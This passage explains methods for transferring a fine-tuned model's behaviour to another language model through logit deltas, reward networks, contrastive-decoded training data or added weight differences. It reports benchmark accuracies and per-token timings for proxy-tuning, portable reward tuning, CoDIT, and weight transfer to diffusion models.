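A list of only five tokens is a more serious limitation in ordinary text, because a delta can't promote a token that isn't on the list. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 models, the chat model's choice was outside the base model's top three at about 8% of positions. Some of those choices would also be missing from the top five, and these are the positions where fine-tuning changed the output most.

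Steering through an interface can also take many more requests. One request normally returns a whole answer, but if the caller has to choose each token, a 300-token answer takes 300 requests, each including all the text so far. With a 100-token prompt, the large model would process about 75,000 tokens instead of 400, unless the provider stores its earlier calculations.

These companies don't usually offer a base model, so adding an ordinary chat delta would apply much the same change twice. A special-purpose delta makes more sense, such as one from a small model trained on a company's own documents. Companies also have a reason to restrict access to token probabilities, because it can be misused to weaken a model's safety training.

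### Training the small model to fit the large one

Proxy-tuning trains the small model without any information about the large model it will steer. Consistent proxy tuning instead adds the large model's logits to the small model's during training and subtracts those of the small base model. The small model therefore learns to make the combined output correct. The drawback is that every training example requires a call to the large model.

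*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls to between 1% and 2% of that. The program goes through the training examples and selects each one that differs enough from those already selected. It calls the large model on these examples and fits a Gaussian process to the logits it gets back. A Gaussian process predicts a value from known values for similar cases and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. During training, the program uses the predicted logits unless their uncertainty is high, in which case it calls the large model.

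They tested this on 11 tasks that involve choosing among a few answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The table gives the average accuracy for four pairs of models.

| Small and large model | Small model fine-tuned | Proxy-tuning | Training with few calls | Large model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 85.33 | 84.92 | 86.85 | 88.58 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 | 87.53 | 81.85 | 87.16 | 90.38 |
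| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 90.81 | 84.03 | 92.10 | 92.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B and 32B | 90.81 | 87.46 | 92.53 | 94.08 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that accuracy with the Llama 2 models rose from 55.92%, the large model's score without any tuning, to 86.85%. But the small model reached 85.33% by itself, so adding the large one raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. Ordinary proxy-tuning did worse than the small fine-tuned model in all four cases, while training with few calls did better in three. This suggests that a small model trained alone can be a poor match for the large model it is meant to steer.

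It is less clear how much the small model learns from the large one's predictions. On one task, performance held up when Xie and colleagues made only 2 calls to the large model for 8,551 training examples, too few for the Gaussian process to learn much about it. They suggest that errors in the Gaussian process's predictions may help by making the small model more robust. The method reduces calls only during training, and all three models still have to run for every answer afterwards.

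### One reward model instead of two small models

EFT needs two small models only because it calculates the reward as the difference between their log-probabilities. Chijiwa and colleagues' method, portable reward tuning, trains one model to produce the reward directly. This reward network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which takes the place of the behaviour delta. Training adjusts only the reward network, so that it and the base model together give a high probability to the correct next token in the fine-tuning data. The objective is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards, one can keep the reward network and replace the base model with a larger or newer one that has the same vocabulary.

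Only the reward network and the large model have to run for each token. With a 7-billion-parameter reward network and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for EFT and 26.0 for the large model alone. A 7-billion-parameter model would need much more than the extra 1.8 milliseconds by itself, so the two models probably ran at the same time. The saving over EFT was small for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which took 22.7 milliseconds per token with a 1-billion-parameter reward network and 24.4 with EFT.

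In Chijiwa and colleagues' tests of arithmetic and instruction-following, using a reward network gave accuracy comparable to EFT's. But someone has to train the reward network, whereas EFT can use existing chat models. Training was also 21% and 30% slower than ordinary fine-tuning for the two image models they timed.

The small network also has to be capable of learning the behaviour. When Chijiwa and colleagues trained a reward on the 1-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model, the model hardly improved at programming. Adding this reward to the 7- and 10-billion-parameter Falcon 3 models lowered their programming scores below those of the untuned versions. Chijiwa and colleagues conclude that a reward that has not captured a skill acts as noise when applied to a larger model.

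### Putting the difference into training data

Another way to avoid running extra models is to use the difference once, to write training examples, and then fine-tune a model on them. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) call their version of this CoDIT in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*. Developers often fine-tune a new student model on answers written by a stronger teacher model. Ichinose and colleagues argue that these answers mix the teacher's knowledge with its ability to follow instructions, and that the student can't absorb much of the knowledge.

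CoDIT therefore writes each answer using the teacher's behaviour delta alone. At each step, it picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor from the teacher's base model to its fine-tuned version. Like contrastive decoding, it uses a cut-off to exclude tokens that are too unlikely, in this case under the fine-tuned teacher. Because the student learns from text, it can have any size, architecture or vocabulary.

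Ichinose and colleagues used three teacher models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to answer about 250,000 instructions, then trained three students on each teacher's answers. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, all nine students scored higher than students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers, by an average of 3.6 points. On MT-Bench, a smaller test of conversations, only five of the nine did.

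A judge model gave the CoDIT answers about the same quality ratings as the ordinary ones, so the students were not simply learning from better answers. Ichinose and colleagues take this as evidence that CoDIT isolates the ability to follow instructions. However, these benchmarks measure how good a judge finds the answers, so they can't show whether the training data contains less of the teacher's knowledge or exaggerates the teacher's habits, making them easier to learn.

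### Adding the weight difference

Ichinose and colleagues also relate the behaviour delta to the change in the teacher's weights. If the change is small, the delta for a token is roughly the sum of the weight changes, each multiplied by the token's sensitivity to that weight, as in the experiment with "tie" and "jacket". This suggests a way to transfer fine-tuning with less computation, by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and adding the difference to another model's weights. The result is a single model that runs at its normal speed and needs no further training.

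Using weight differences requires the two models to have the same architecture, because each number in the difference needs a corresponding weight to change. This rules out up-scaling from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but weight differences can replace EFT when the second model is a modified version of the first.

In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested this on diffusion language models that had changed a great deal from their original base models. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over several rounds, in a flexible order rather than from left to right. Developers often make one by training an ordinary base model further, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. Dream-7B, for example, began as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

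In a controlled test, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned both of these base models on the same 100,000 mathematics problems. They then added the resulting change in the Qwen model's weights to the untuned diffusion model. They did the same with a second pair of models and 100,000 programming examples. In both subjects, this gave the diffusion models much of the improvement that direct fine-tuning produced, or more.

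The two kinds of fine-tuning changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for programming. Yet the changes they caused in the diffusion model's internal activity were much more alike. Very different weight changes can evidently have similar effects on what a model does, so comparing weights is a poor way to judge whether two models learned the same behaviour.

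Qin and colleagues also used weight differences from published chat models. The one from Qwen2.5-7B raised Dream-7B's score on the MATH-500 competition problems by 19.4 points, an unusually large gain. For each model, they used one benchmark to choose how strongly to add the difference, then kept that strength for the other benchmarks, where scores rose by an average of 4.8 points. For diffusion models that were already fine-tuned, mixing their own weight difference with the chat model's raised scores on all nine benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points on those not used to choose the mixture.
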